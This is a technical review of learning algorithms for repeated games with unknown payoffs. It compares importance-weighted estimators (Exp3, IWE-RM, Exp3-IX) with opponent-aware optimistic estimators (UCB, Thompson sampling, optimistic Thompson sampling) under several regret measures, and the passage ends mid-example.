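# Learning against fixed and changing opponents in repeated games: importance-weighted and opponent-aware estimators compared

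## The game, the opponents and the ways to score a learner

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, and each can use what happened earlier to decide what to do next. The players may not know the payoffs, though game theory often assumes they do. For example, someone defending a computer network chooses a defence and an intruder chooses an attack, but at the start neither knows how likely each defence is to catch each attack. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives this example and also mentions advertisers competing against bots that click on their ads.

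A player in this position has to learn both the payoffs and the opponent's habits. It can learn from its own rewards alone, treating the opponent as part of the environment, or it can also use the opponent's moves when they are visible. Two studies supply most of the direct comparisons between these approaches. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests the competing learners on random payoff tables, a radar problem and a traffic-routing problem. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a radar that switches frequencies while a jammer tries to match them. The 2026 paper's four authors all worked on the 2024 paper too, so the two studies are not independent checks on each other.

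### One round of play

Call the player of interest the learner. It has $K$ actions, and the game lasts $T$ rounds. Round $t$ goes like this:

1. The learner draws an action $a_t$ from a probability distribution $x_t$, its strategy for the round.
2. At the same moment the opponent draws an action $b_t$ from its own distribution $y_t$. Neither player sees the other's choice beforehand.
3. The learner receives the reward $f(a_t, b_t)$ plus random noise that averages out to zero. Here $f$ is the payoff table, with one entry for each pair of actions, and the learner does not know it.
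4. The learner may or may not get to see $b_t$.

If the learner sees only its reward, it has bandit feedback. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler who plays one machine learns what it pays but nothing about the others. If the learner also sees the opponent's action $b_t$, it has observed-action feedback. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, call these two settings "uninformed" and "informed". However, O'Donoghue and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use "bandit feedback" for the observed-action setting. In a third setting, full information, the learner finds out after each round what every one of its actions would have earned. This setting is mostly used as a theoretical benchmark.

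A learner that sees the opponent's action $b_t$ knows which column of the payoff table applied in that round, but to have full information it must also know or learn the other entries in that column.

The payoff table stays the same from the first round to the last. What can change is $y_t$, and with it the expected reward of each action,

$$f(a, y_t) = \sum_b y_t(b)\, f(a,b).$$

In *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) make the same point about games in general: a player's rewards drift because the other players change how they play, even when the rules stay the same.

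In a small example game, each player has two actions, and the learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent's action and 0 if it does not, with no noise. The opponent initially plays the first action 80% of the time, and later only 20% of the time. The learner's average reward per round therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for the first action and rises from 0.2 to 0.8 for the second. The four entries of the payoff table (1, 0, 0, 1) do not change, so anything the learner has found out about the table is still true, but its old conclusion about which action is better is now wrong. A learner that observes only its own rewards cannot tell whether the table or the opponent has changed.

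### Four kinds of opponent

A **stationary opponent** draws every action from one fixed distribution. An example is a goalkeeper who dives left four times out of five, whoever is taking the penalty. The simplest jammer in the radar study by Liu and colleagues is also stationary. It chooses among three frequency patterns with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 throughout the game.

A **scheduled-switching opponent** keeps one distribution for a set number of rounds and then changes to another, regardless of what the learner does. Examples are a rival shop that prices one way on weekdays and another at weekends, and the opponent in the matching game when it switches from 80% to 20%. Li and colleagues test their learners against an opponent whose strategy changes every 50 rounds.

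A **history-dependent opponent** sets its distribution by a rule applied to recent play, $y_t = \pi(h_t)$, where $h_t$ lists both players' actions over the last $k$ rounds and $\pi$ is the rule. The best-known rule of this type is tit-for-tat, which returns a favour with a favour and a slight with a slight, and has $k = 1$. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) gives the similar example of robot soccer teams that move between pre-defined behaviours as the match develops. In the version that Liu and colleagues study, the rule is fixed and the distribution changes because the history does. The learner's own actions are part of that history, so they affect the distribution it will face next. The number of possible histories grows quickly with the opponent's memory. In a game with two actions per player, there are 4 histories of length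 one and 64 of length three.

A **best-responding opponent** knows the payoff table and the learner's current strategy $x_t$, but not which action the learner will draw from it. It picks the action that gives the learner the lowest expected reward. If the learner in the matching game plays the first action with probability 0.7, this opponent plays the second, and the learner's expected reward is 0.3. The learner does best with an even split, which earns 0.5 in expectation. This opponent is a hard test, though Li and colleagues themselves call an opponent with full knowledge of the table unrealistic.

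### Three kinds of regret

A learner's total reward is hard to interpret on its own because any learner can score well against a weak opponent. Researchers therefore subtract the total from a benchmark and call the difference regret. The learner's expected total is $G_T = \sum_{t=1}^T f(x_t, y_t)$, where $f(x_t, y_t)$ is the average reward when the learner and opponent draw their actions from the distributions $x_t$ and $y_t$. If the opponent's distributions are themselves random, the studies average over that randomness too.

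External regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight:

$$\text{External}_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T f(a, y_t) - G_T.$$

Liu and colleagues call this static regret, and Li and colleagues call it adversarial regret.

Tracking regret compares the learner with the best action in each round, given the opponent's distribution at that time:

$$\text{Tracking}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \max_a f(a, y_t) - G_T.$$

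This measure is one case of what Liu and colleagues call universal regret, which allows any sequence of strategies as the benchmark. The benchmark here is the best reply to the opponent's action probabilities. The best reply to each action drawn would earn 1 in every round of the matching game, which no learner could approach without knowing the draws in advance.

Nash regret, the measure used by O'Donoghue and colleagues, compares the learner with the equilibrium value of the game:

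$$\text{Nash}_T = T\,V^* - G_T, \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_y f(x,y).$$

$V^*$ is the highest average payoff the learner could guarantee against any opponent if it knew the table. In the matching game, a learner that plays the first action with probability $p$ can guarantee only the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This is largest when $p = 0.5$, so $V^* = 0.5$.

Regret is sublinear if $\text{Regret}_T / T$ shrinks towards zero (or below it), so that the learner's average shortfall against the benchmark disappears in the long run. For example, regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ is sublinear. If it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, the average is 0.01 per round. Li and colleagues call a learner "no-regret" only if its external regret is sublinear against every possible sequence of opponent actions.

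Suppose the matching game runs for 100 rounds with the opponent at 80% and then 100 more with the opponent at 20%. The benchmarks are as follows.

| Benchmark | First 100 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best single action (external) | 80 | 100 |
| Best action in each round (tracking) | 80 | 160 |
| Equilibrium value (Nash) | 50 | 100 |

In the first 100 rounds the opponent is stationary, and the benchmarks for external and tracking regret are equal. This is no accident of the numbers. If $y_t = y$ in every round, the same action maximises $f(a, y)$ every time, so

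$$\sum_{t=1}^T \max_a f(a, y) = T \max_a f(a, y) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T f(a, y),$$

and the two regrets coincide, as Liu and colleagues note for their stationary jammer.

External regret and tracking regret differ once the opponent switches. A learner that plays the first action for all 200 rounds earns 80 before the switch and 20 after it, so its external regret is zero and its tracking regret is 60. A learner that takes ten rounds to notice the switch and then changes its action earns 80 + 2 + 72 = 154, so its tracking regret is 6 and its external regret is −54. External regret can be negative because it compares a learner that can change actions with the best single action.

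Tracking regret is always at least as large as external regret, which is always at least as large as Nash regret. The first inequality holds because choosing the best action afresh each round cannot do worse than choosing once. Ito and colleagues give a short proof of the second. A player using its equilibrium strategy earns at least $V^*$ on average in every round, whatever the opponent does. That strategy is a mixture of single actions, so at least one of those actions must have done as well as the mixture over the whole game.

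All of these formulas treat the opponent's actual play as fixed, so they leave out how a history-dependent opponent would have responded to different actions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) try to address this with a new measure in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. Li and colleagues also report a cruder score, the percentage of rounds with a negative reward. This negative-reward share depends on where zero lies in the payoff table, and it is always 0% in the matching game, where no reward is negative.

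### An estimator and an update rule

Each learner in the two central studies combines an estimator with an update rule. After each round, the estimator produces a reward estimate $\tilde r_t(a)$ for every action, including those the learner did not take, and the update rule uses these estimates to compute the next strategy $x_{t+1}$. *Learning in games*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Farina, 2024), presents this as the general recipe for bandit feedback, in which a rule designed for full information receives estimates in place of the rewards it lacks. The estimates can come from the learner's own outcomes or from the opponent's observed actions. A name such as IWE-Hedge gives the estimator first and the update rule second. IWE is the importance-weighted estimator, which needs only the learner's own rewards. Separating the two parts also makes experiments cleaner, because changing the estimator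 while keeping the rule isolates how much the learner gains from observing the opponent's actions.

**Hedge** multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of its latest reward and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{x_t(a)\, e^{\eta \tilde r_t(a)}}{\sum_{a'} x_t(a')\, e^{\eta \tilde r_t(a')}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how much the strategy changes in response to rewards. In the matching game with full information, an even starting strategy and $\eta = 0.5$, if the opponent plays its first action, the learner's two actions earn rewards of 1 and 0. Their weights become $0.5 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.824$ and $0.5$, and after rescaling the learner plays the first action with probability 0.62. With a constant learning rate, rewards affect the strategy only through each action's sum. If the opponent plays its second action in the next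 round, the two sums are equal again and the strategy returns to 50–50.

**Regret matching** keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the learner's strategy did:

$$R_t(a) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big[\tilde r_s(a) - \textstyle\sum_{a'} x_s(a')\,\tilde r_s(a')\big], \qquad x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(0, R_t(a))}{\sum_{a'} \max(0, R_t(a'))}.$$

If no total is positive, the learner may play any strategy, such as an even mixture. (Li and colleagues subtract the reward of the action drawn, which gives the same result on average.) In the same opening round, the even strategy earns 0.5 on average, so the totals are 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Regret matching, which has no learning rate to tune, ignores the negative total and puts all the probability on the first action, whereas Hedge put only 0.62 on it. If the opponent then plays its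 second action, both totals become 0.5 and the learner returns to an even split.

With full information and rewards between 0 and 1, both rules have sublinear external regret against any opponent. For Hedge, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives

$$\text{External}_T \le \sqrt{2T \ln K} \quad \text{with} \quad \eta = \sqrt{2 \ln K / T}.$$

This learning rate balances two sources of regret. If $\eta$ is too small, the strategy takes a long time to move away from its uniform start, which adds about $\ln K / \eta$ to the regret. If $\eta$ is too large, the strategy changes too much in response to single rounds, which adds about $\eta T / 2$.

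For regret matching the bound is

$$\text{External}_T \le \sqrt{TK},$$

which appears both in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) and in the lecture notes, where Farina proves it in a few lines. Treat the positive totals as a vector. The strategy is proportional to that vector, and the strategy's average advantage over itself is zero, so each round's change is at right angles to the vector. By Pythagoras, the squared length can then grow by at most the squared size of the change, which is no more than $K$. After $T$ rounds the length is at most $\sqrt{TK}$, and no single total can exceed it.

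The bounds differ mainly in how they depend on the number of actions. Over 10,000 rounds, they are about 118 for Hedge and 141 for regret matching with two actions, and about 280 and 707 with 50 actions. Actual regret can be lower, and Farina remarks that regret matching tends to do better than Hedge in practice despite its weaker bound. The bounds also cover only external regret, which is the shortfall from the best single action. Over the 200 rounds of the matching game, Hedge with full information can fall at most 17 short of that action, so its expected total is at least about 83. An ideal player who followed the opponent's switch would earn 160.

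## Estimating rewards from one's own outcomes

The importance-weighted estimator divides each observed reward by the probability with which the learner chose the action, and counts the rewards of the actions not taken as zero. Without the division, the estimates would favour the actions the learner already plays most. An action with an average reward of 0.8 that the learner plays in one round out of twenty would be estimated at 0.04 on average, while an action with an average reward of 0.5 that it plays in half the rounds would be estimated at 0.25.

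### Why dividing by the probability works

Let $r_t$ be the reward the learner observes in round $t$, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The estimate for each action $a$ is

$$\tilde r_t(a) = \begin{cases} r_t / x_t(a) & \text{if } a = a_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Given everything that happened before round $t$, the learner plays $a$ with probability $x_t(a)$, and its reward in that case averages $f(a, y_t)$. The estimate therefore averages

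$$x_t(a) \cdot \frac{f(a,y_t)}{x_t(a)} + \big(1 - x_t(a)\big) \cdot 0 = f(a, y_t),$$

which is the true expected reward. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The proof requires that $x_t(a)$ is above zero and that the opponent chooses its action without seeing the learner's. Otherwise the opponent can do anything, including react to every earlier round.

Liu and colleagues prove that a learner's expected external regret is the same whether one computes it from the true costs or from unbiased estimates of them. Single estimates can be far off, but their errors cancel on average because the learner fixes its strategy for a round before that round's estimate exists. With a biased estimator, the errors can add up from round to round.

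### Weighting rewards or weighting losses

Suppose the learner plays an action with probability 0.05 and the action always pays 0.8. The estimate is 0.8/0.05 = 16 when the learner plays it and 0 otherwise. A second version of the estimator converts the reward into a loss, $1 - r_t$, divides the loss by the probability, and converts back:

$$\tilde r_t(a) = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - r_t)/x_t(a) & \text{if } a = a_t, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

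The estimate is now 1 − 0.2/0.05 = −3 when the learner plays the action and 1 otherwise. Both versions are unbiased, but their variances differ by a factor of 16.

| Form | Estimate if played (5%) | Estimate if not played (95%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 16 | 0 | 0.8 | 12.16 |
| Loss | −3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

For an action that always pays $r$ and that the learner plays with probability $x$, the variance of the estimate is $r^2(1-x)/x$ in the reward form and $(1-r)^2(1-x)/x$ in the loss form. The loss form therefore has lower variance only for actions that pay more than 0.5. For an action that pays 0.2, the two variances in the table would be swapped. In both forms, the variance grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero.

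Hedge provides a better reason to write the estimator in terms of losses, because it exponentiates the estimates. With a learning rate of 0.5, an estimate of 16 multiplies the weight by $e^8$, or about 3,000, after a single play. In the loss form, no estimate exceeds 1. The extreme values are all negative, so they can only shrink a weight towards zero. The standard proof needs a bound on the exponential that holds for negative exponents of any size but only for moderate positive ones.

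Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, used the reward form and controlled the exponential differently. Their learner spreads a share $\gamma$ of its probability evenly over all $K$ actions, so no action's probability falls below $\gamma/K$ and no estimate exceeds $K/\gamma$. They also wanted this exploration because the learner might otherwise miss a good action whose first few rewards happened to be low. The loss form reduces this danger because playing an action can only lower its weight relative to the others, whereas in the reward form playing an action can only raise its relative weight.

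### IWE-Hedge, or Exp3

Feeding these estimates into Hedge gives IWE-Hedge, which most of the literature calls Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Li and colleagues write it in terms of losses.

In the opening round of the matching game, the learner again starts with an even strategy and a learning rate of 0.5, and the opponent plays its first action. If the learner also plays its first action, it earns 1, both estimates equal 1, and the strategy stays at 50–50. If it plays its second action, it earns 0, the estimates are 1 and −1, and the probability of the first action rises to 0.73. With full information, Hedge raised this probability to 0.62 in either case. The average of 0.50 and 0.73 is also about 0.62, so the learner moves toward the better action by about the same amount on average, but the size of each change depends on which action it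 draws.

These jumps increase the regret bound. Writing $\tilde\ell_t(a) = 1 - \tilde r_t(a)$ for the estimated loss, the analysis of Hedge gives

$$\text{External}_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a x_t(a)\, \tilde\ell_t(a)^2\Big].$$

The squared estimate for an action averages at most $1/x_t(a)$, which is very large for a rare action. However, the formula multiplies it by $x_t(a)$, so the probabilities cancel and each action contributes at most 1. The whole bound is then $\ln K/\eta + \eta TK/2$, and the best learning rate, $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$, gives

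$$\text{External}_T \le \sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$

This bound has the order $\sqrt{T|A|\log|A|}$ that Li and colleagues list, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $K$. It is $\sqrt K$ times the full-information bound. Over 10,000 rounds, it is about 167 with two actions and 1,978 with 50, compared with 118 and 280 for Hedge with full information.

Much of this gap is unavoidable for a learner that sees only its own rewards. Auer and colleagues proved that for any such learner, some reward distributions cause regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$. Exp3 is therefore within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln K}$ of the best possible guarantee, and Farina describes a different update rule that removes this factor while keeping the same estimator. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) gives a nearly optimal algorithm that works directly on the observed losses, without importance weighting.

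Auer and colleagues also applied their method to unknown matrix games, in which the learner never sees the payoff table or the opponent's moves. They showed that the learner's average reward still approaches at least the equilibrium value, with a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt T$.

### IWE-RM and its forced exploration

Li and colleagues combine the same estimator with regret matching and present the result, IWE-RM, as new. The learner keeps regret matching's running totals but computes them from the plain reward estimates. The rule then produces a recommended strategy $\hat x_t$, and the learner actually plays

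$$x_t(a) = (1-\gamma)\,\hat x_t(a) + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The second term is necessary because regret matching gives zero probability to any action whose total is not positive, whereas Hedge gives every action a positive probability. An action with zero probability is never played, so its estimated reward stays at zero whatever reward it would have produced.

In the matching game, this can lock the learner into the worse action. Suppose that $\gamma = 0$ and the opponent plays its second action 80% of the time. Until the learner's first success, its totals stay at zero and it plays both actions equally often. If that success comes from the first action, the totals become 1 and −1, and all the probability goes to the first action. After that, the second action's total can only fall, so the learner never tries it again. This happens with probability 0.2 and adds an average of 0.6 to the regret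 in each remaining round. The expected regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$.

A positive $\gamma$ prevents this but has its own cost. Li and colleagues bound the total regret by adding two parts:

- **Exploration cost.** The strategy the learner plays differs from the recommended one, which costs at most $2\gamma$ per round, or $2\gamma T$ in total.
- **Variance.** The right-angle argument for regret matching still works with estimated rewards. The squared length of the vector of positive totals grows each round by at most the summed squares of the estimates. These squares average about $1/x_t(a)$ per action, and no probability is below $\gamma/K$, so the sum over actions is of order $K^2/\gamma$. After $T$ rounds the length is of order $K\sqrt{T/\gamma}$.

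Raising $\gamma$ increases the exploration cost and reduces the variance. The two parts are of the same size when $\gamma$ is of order $K^{2/3}T^{-1/3}$, and the bound is then

$$\text{External}_T = O\big(T^{2/3}K^{2/3}\big).$$

This bound is worse than Hedge's because Hedge's proof weights each squared estimate by the action's probability, while the proof for regret matching adds the squares unweighted. Halving the bound on average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds for IWE-RM and four times as many for Exp3. The exploration rate can also be very high. With 50 actions, 10,000 rounds and no noise, Li and colleagues' proof uses $\gamma = 0.5$, so the learner would ignore its own estimates in half of all rounds. Still, the regret bound is only an upper bound from one proof, and IWE-RM could do much better in practice.

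### How far single runs can stray from the average

The bounds above limit regret averaged over the learner's random draws. A radar operator or network defender plays the game only once, so is more concerned with realised regret, the best single action's total reward minus what the learner earned in that run.

Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, proved that for every sufficiently long game there is a two-action problem in which Exp3's realised regret is at least $T/4$ with a probability that does not shrink as the game gets longer. The theorem does not give the size of this probability. The variance of the regret is therefore of order $T^2$, the largest order possible when losses are bounded. The result covers Exp3 with a fixed learning rate of order $1/\sqrt T$ and no added exploration, as well as several related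 algorithms.

In their bad case, the losses of two actions, A and B, are scheduled to change halfway through the game. In the first half, A loses a small amount per round and B loses nothing. In the second half, A loses nothing and B loses 1 per round. A is the better action over the whole game, but the learner rightly moves to B in the first half, and A's probability becomes tiny. If the learner then plays A once more, it divides A's loss by that tiny probability, and A's estimated loss becomes very large.

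For example, suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and A's first-half loss is 0.4 per round. If the learner plays A when its probability is 1 in 20,000, that play adds 0.4 × 20,000 = 8,000 to A's estimated loss. In the second half, B's estimated loss rises by about 1 per round, to at most about 5,000. This is still below A's, so the learner stays with B to the end. It loses about 5,000, while playing A throughout would have lost 2,000. In a luckier run, A's estimated loss might be about 1,200 at half-time. The learner would then switch to A after roughly 1,200 more rounds and finish several hundred ahead of the best single action. Expected regret stays small because runs like this offset those with large regret.

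### Implicit exploration

The usual repair adds a small constant $\gamma$ to the probability before dividing:

$$\tilde\ell_t(a) = \begin{cases} (1 - r_t)/(x_t(a) + \gamma) & \text{if } a = a_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this estimate for learners who also see the losses of some actions they did not take. Hedge with this estimate is called Exp3-IX, where IX stands for "implicit exploration". *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes the method as "merely pretending to explore". Implicit exploration changes only the estimates, unlike explicit exploration, which changes how often the learner plays each action.

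No estimated loss can now exceed $1/\gamma$, but the estimates are biased. They are too low on average, especially for rare actions, so these actions look slightly better than they are and the learner returns to them more often. In the earlier example, with probability 0.05, reward 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.01$, the mean estimated reward rises from 0.80 to 0.83 and the variance falls from 0.76 to 0.53. The effect is much larger for very rare actions. In the 10,000-round game, setting $\gamma$ to half the usual learning rate makes it about 0.004, and the unlucky play of A then adds about 95 to A's estimated loss instead of 8,000.

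Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, proved that this is enough to control realised regret. With $\eta = 2\gamma = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, Exp3-IX has realised regret of at most

$$2\sqrt{2KT\ln K} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln K}} + 1\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\delta$ at once. With two actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 16,000 at 99% probability. A quarter of the rounds, the loss that Pogodin and Lattimore's result allows for plain Exp3, would be 250,000.

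Earlier methods with guarantees of this kind, such as Exp3.P, forced the learner to keep sampling every action, which adds regret when most actions are bad. Neu compared Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on a problem with ten actions and a million rounds. Eight actions had an average loss of 0.5 throughout, and a ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, which made it the best choice overall. Over 50 runs and a wide range of learning rates, Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P and adapted to the change more reliably than Exp3. Neu also noticed that in several experiments Exp3-IX still played every action roughly $\sqrt T$ times, although the algorithm doesn't require this.

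Li and colleagues implemented several variants of Exp3, including the one by Kocák and colleagues, and compared the opponent-aware learners with the best performer, their IWE-Hedge baseline.

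## Estimating rewards from the opponent's observed actions

"Opponent model" can mean a model of the payoffs or of the opponent's behaviour. A payoff-model estimator computes the reward that each of the learner's actions would have earned against the action the opponent just played. The learner must know or learn the payoff table, but does not have to predict the opponent's behaviour. A strategy-model estimator predicts the opponent's distribution $y_t$ and averages the payoff table over it.

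Suppose the learner in the matching game knows the payoff table, and the opponent has played its first action in 80% of rounds so far. If the opponent plays that action again, a payoff-model estimator gives rewards of 1 and 0 for the learner's two actions. A strategy-model estimator gives 0.8 and 0.2, whatever the opponent did this round. If the true probability of that action is 80%, both estimators are right on average, but the payoff-model estimates switch between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from round to round.

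A change in the opponent's behaviour makes a model of its strategy out of date, but not a model of the payoffs. If the opponent plays its first action 80% of the time for 100 rounds and then switches to 20%, a learner that counts all past actions equally will still estimate that action's probability at about 60% fifty rounds after the switch.

### Learning the entries of the table

Li and colleagues give the learner a belief about every entry $f(a,b)$, in the form of a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. The belief starts with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_p^2$. Suppose the noise in each reward has variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the pair $(a,b)$ has come up $n$ times with rewards adding up to $S$. Bayes' rule then gives

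$$\mu(a,b) = \frac{S}{n + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_p^2}, \qquad \sigma^2(a,b) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_p^2}.$$

With a starting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the starting belief has a tenth of the weight of one observation. If the first reward is 0.7, the mean moves from 0 to 0.7/1.1 = 0.64 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.30. After four rewards totaling 2.4, the mean is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.16. The standard deviation depends only on how often the pair has come up, not on the rewards.

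Each round gives the learner information about one entry, $f(a_t, b_t)$, but the estimator must estimate a reward for every action in the column for $b_t$. If each player has 50 actions, then after the opponent plays an action for the first time, the learner has evidence about one entry of that column and only its starting belief about the other 49.

Estimation is easier when payoffs are related. Li and colleagues also allow payoffs that depend on a few shared parameters, and payoffs drawn from a Gaussian process, a model in which similar pairs of actions have correlated payoffs. If two payoffs have a correlation of 0.8, a first reward of 0.7 for one raises the mean of the other, still unseen, from 0 to 0.51 and cuts its standard deviation from 1 to 0.65.

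### From beliefs to optimistic estimates

The simplest estimate of an entry is its mean, but if an untested action starts with a low mean, the learner may never play it, even if it is good. The usual remedy is optimism, which sets the estimate above the mean by an amount that shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the action is bad, the learner finds out by trying it.

Li and colleagues compare three ways to turn a belief into an estimate:

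- **Upper confidence bound (UCB)** adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, $\mu + \beta\sigma$, and caps the result at 1. The multiplier $\beta$ rises with the number of actions and rounds.
- **Thompson sampling (TS)** takes one random draw from the belief, also capped at 1.
- **Optimistic Thompson sampling (OTS)** takes $M$ random draws, keeps the largest, and clips it to lie between 0 and 1.

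The table below gives typical estimates for the entry in the example above, with $\beta = 2$ and $M = 10$. For the two random methods, these are medians.

| Estimate | No observations | Four observations |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| TS | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| OTS | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A single Thompson draw is as likely to fall below the mean as above it, so it is optimistic only half the time. The largest of ten draws falls below the mean about once in a thousand times.

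The learner passes the estimates for the column $b_t$ to Hedge or regret matching, and the resulting algorithms have names such as UCB-Hedge and OTS-RM. UCB-Hedge is Li and colleagues' name for GP-MW, an earlier algorithm by Sessa and colleagues (2019) that models the payoffs with a Gaussian process. Li and colleagues' additions include the optimistic draws and the versions with regret matching.

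### Learners that solve the estimated game

O'Donoghue and colleagues had already adapted UCB to unknown payoff tables, but their learner uses the estimates differently. It computes an optimistic value for every entry of the table and then plays the equilibrium strategy of that optimistic game. If each player has $K$ actions, the value of an entry seen $n$ times is its average reward plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2T^2K^2)}{\max(1,n)}}.$$

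This bonus is conservative. In a game of 1,000 rounds with two actions per player, it stays above 1, the full range of the payoffs, until the learner has seen the entry 32 times.

This learner uses the opponent's action only to identify which entry to update. Even with perfect knowledge of the matching game, it would split its play evenly against the 80% opponent and earn 0.5 per round. Hedge, given the column for each observed action, would shift towards the first action, and its reward would approach 0.8 per round. The equilibrium strategy suits Nash regret, the benchmark that O'Donoghue and colleagues chose.

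Their other method, K-learning, values an uncertain payoff $X$ at $\tau \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{X/\tau}]$, where $\tau$ is a positive constant. For a normal belief this equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\tau)$, so the bonus is proportional to the variance and falls like $1/n$, faster than UCB's $1/\sqrt n$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the bonus is 1 for an unseen entry and 0.02 for the entry with four observations. The algorithm searches for the $\tau$ and the mixture of opponent actions that together make the learner's prospects look worst. It then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value divided by $\tau$, but the bonus itself involves no randomness.

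*Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, 2025) presents an evolutionary method called CoEBL. In each round, CoEBL mutates the average reward of every entry in the game matrix by adding a normal random number. The mean of this number is a bonus much like UCB's, and its standard deviation is $1/n$ for an entry seen $n$ times. CoEBL then solves the mutated game and replaces its previous strategy only if the new one has a strictly better worst case in that game. The new strategy already has the best possible worst case, so this selection step matters only when the two tie. The mutation also differs little from UCB's bonus. In Lin's rock-paper-scissors settings, an entry seen 100 times gets an average bonus of 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.01, while UCB's bonus is also about 0.61. (Lin's proof requires a bonus twice as large.) Lin lists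 CoEBL as using only the learner's own rewards, but it has to count how often each pair of actions occurs, so it also needs to observe the opponent's actions.

### Which part of regret optimism controls

Li and colleagues split the regret of a single round into three parts. For any comparison action $a$,

$$f(a,b_t) - f(a_t,b_t) = \underbrace{\tilde r_t(a) - \tilde r_t(a_t)}_{\text{update rule}} + \underbrace{f(a,b_t) - \tilde r_t(a)}_{\text{underestimate}} + \underbrace{\tilde r_t(a_t) - f(a_t,b_t)}_{\text{overestimate}}.$$

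The identity holds for any estimates because they cancel when the parts are added. The update-rule part is the regret the learner would have if its estimates were the true rewards. Its sum over the game is small because Hedge and regret matching have low regret on any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. The underestimate is how far the learner undervalues the comparison action, and the overestimate is how far it overvalues the action it took.

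Suppose that against the opponent's current action, $a$ would earn 0.8 and the learner's action earns 0.5, so the regret is 0.3. The learner estimates its own action at 0.6. If it estimates $a$ at 0.9, the three parts are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The estimates correctly rank $a$ higher, so the update rule shifts towards it. If the learner estimates $a$ at 0.3 instead, the parts are −0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The true regret is still 0.3, but the estimates now rank the learner's current action higher, so the update rule does not shift towards $a$.

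Optimism controls the underestimate, which cannot be positive if the estimate is at least as high as the true reward. It also makes the overestimate larger, but this is worthwhile because the learner corrects overestimates by playing the overvalued action against $b_t$ and seeing a reward for exactly that entry. An underestimate may remain uncorrected because the learner may not play the undervalued action again.

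Li and colleagues allow an estimate to fail to exceed the true reward with probability of order $1/\sqrt T$, so the failures add at most order $\sqrt T$ to the regret. Over 10,000 rounds, $1/\sqrt T$ is 1%. The number of draws OTS needs to reach that level depends on how wrong the belief is. It needs 27 draws if the true reward is one standard deviation above the belief's mean, and about 200 if it is two. A single Thompson draw would fail 84% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

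The importance-weighted estimator instead avoids underestimates by being unbiased. Both kinds of error average to zero when the average also includes the learner's choice of action. However, the estimates can lie far outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes the update-rule part larger.

### How Thompson sampling fails

O'Donoghue and colleagues gave the first example of Thompson sampling failing in an unknown game. Their version draws one complete payoff table from the learner's beliefs in each round and plays the equilibrium strategy for it. In their game, the learner knows three of the four payoffs:

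| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 1 or −1 | 0 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0 | −1 |

The learner's prior gives equal probability to the two possible values of the unknown payoff, 1 and −1, and the true value is 1. When the learner draws 1 from this prior, it plays its first action. When it draws −1, the equilibrium strategy is an even split between its two actions. The opponent always plays its second action, so the learner never observes the unknown payoff and keeps drawing −1 half the time. It therefore plays its second action in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time. UCB and K-learning avoid this problem because they give the unknown payoff an optimistic value.

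A learner that only estimates the column for the opponent's observed action would avoid it too, because the unknown payoff is in the other column. However, Li and colleagues found that Thompson sampling with regret matching (TS-RM) can fail for a different reason. Their game has the payoffs

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1-\Delta \\ 1-\Delta & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

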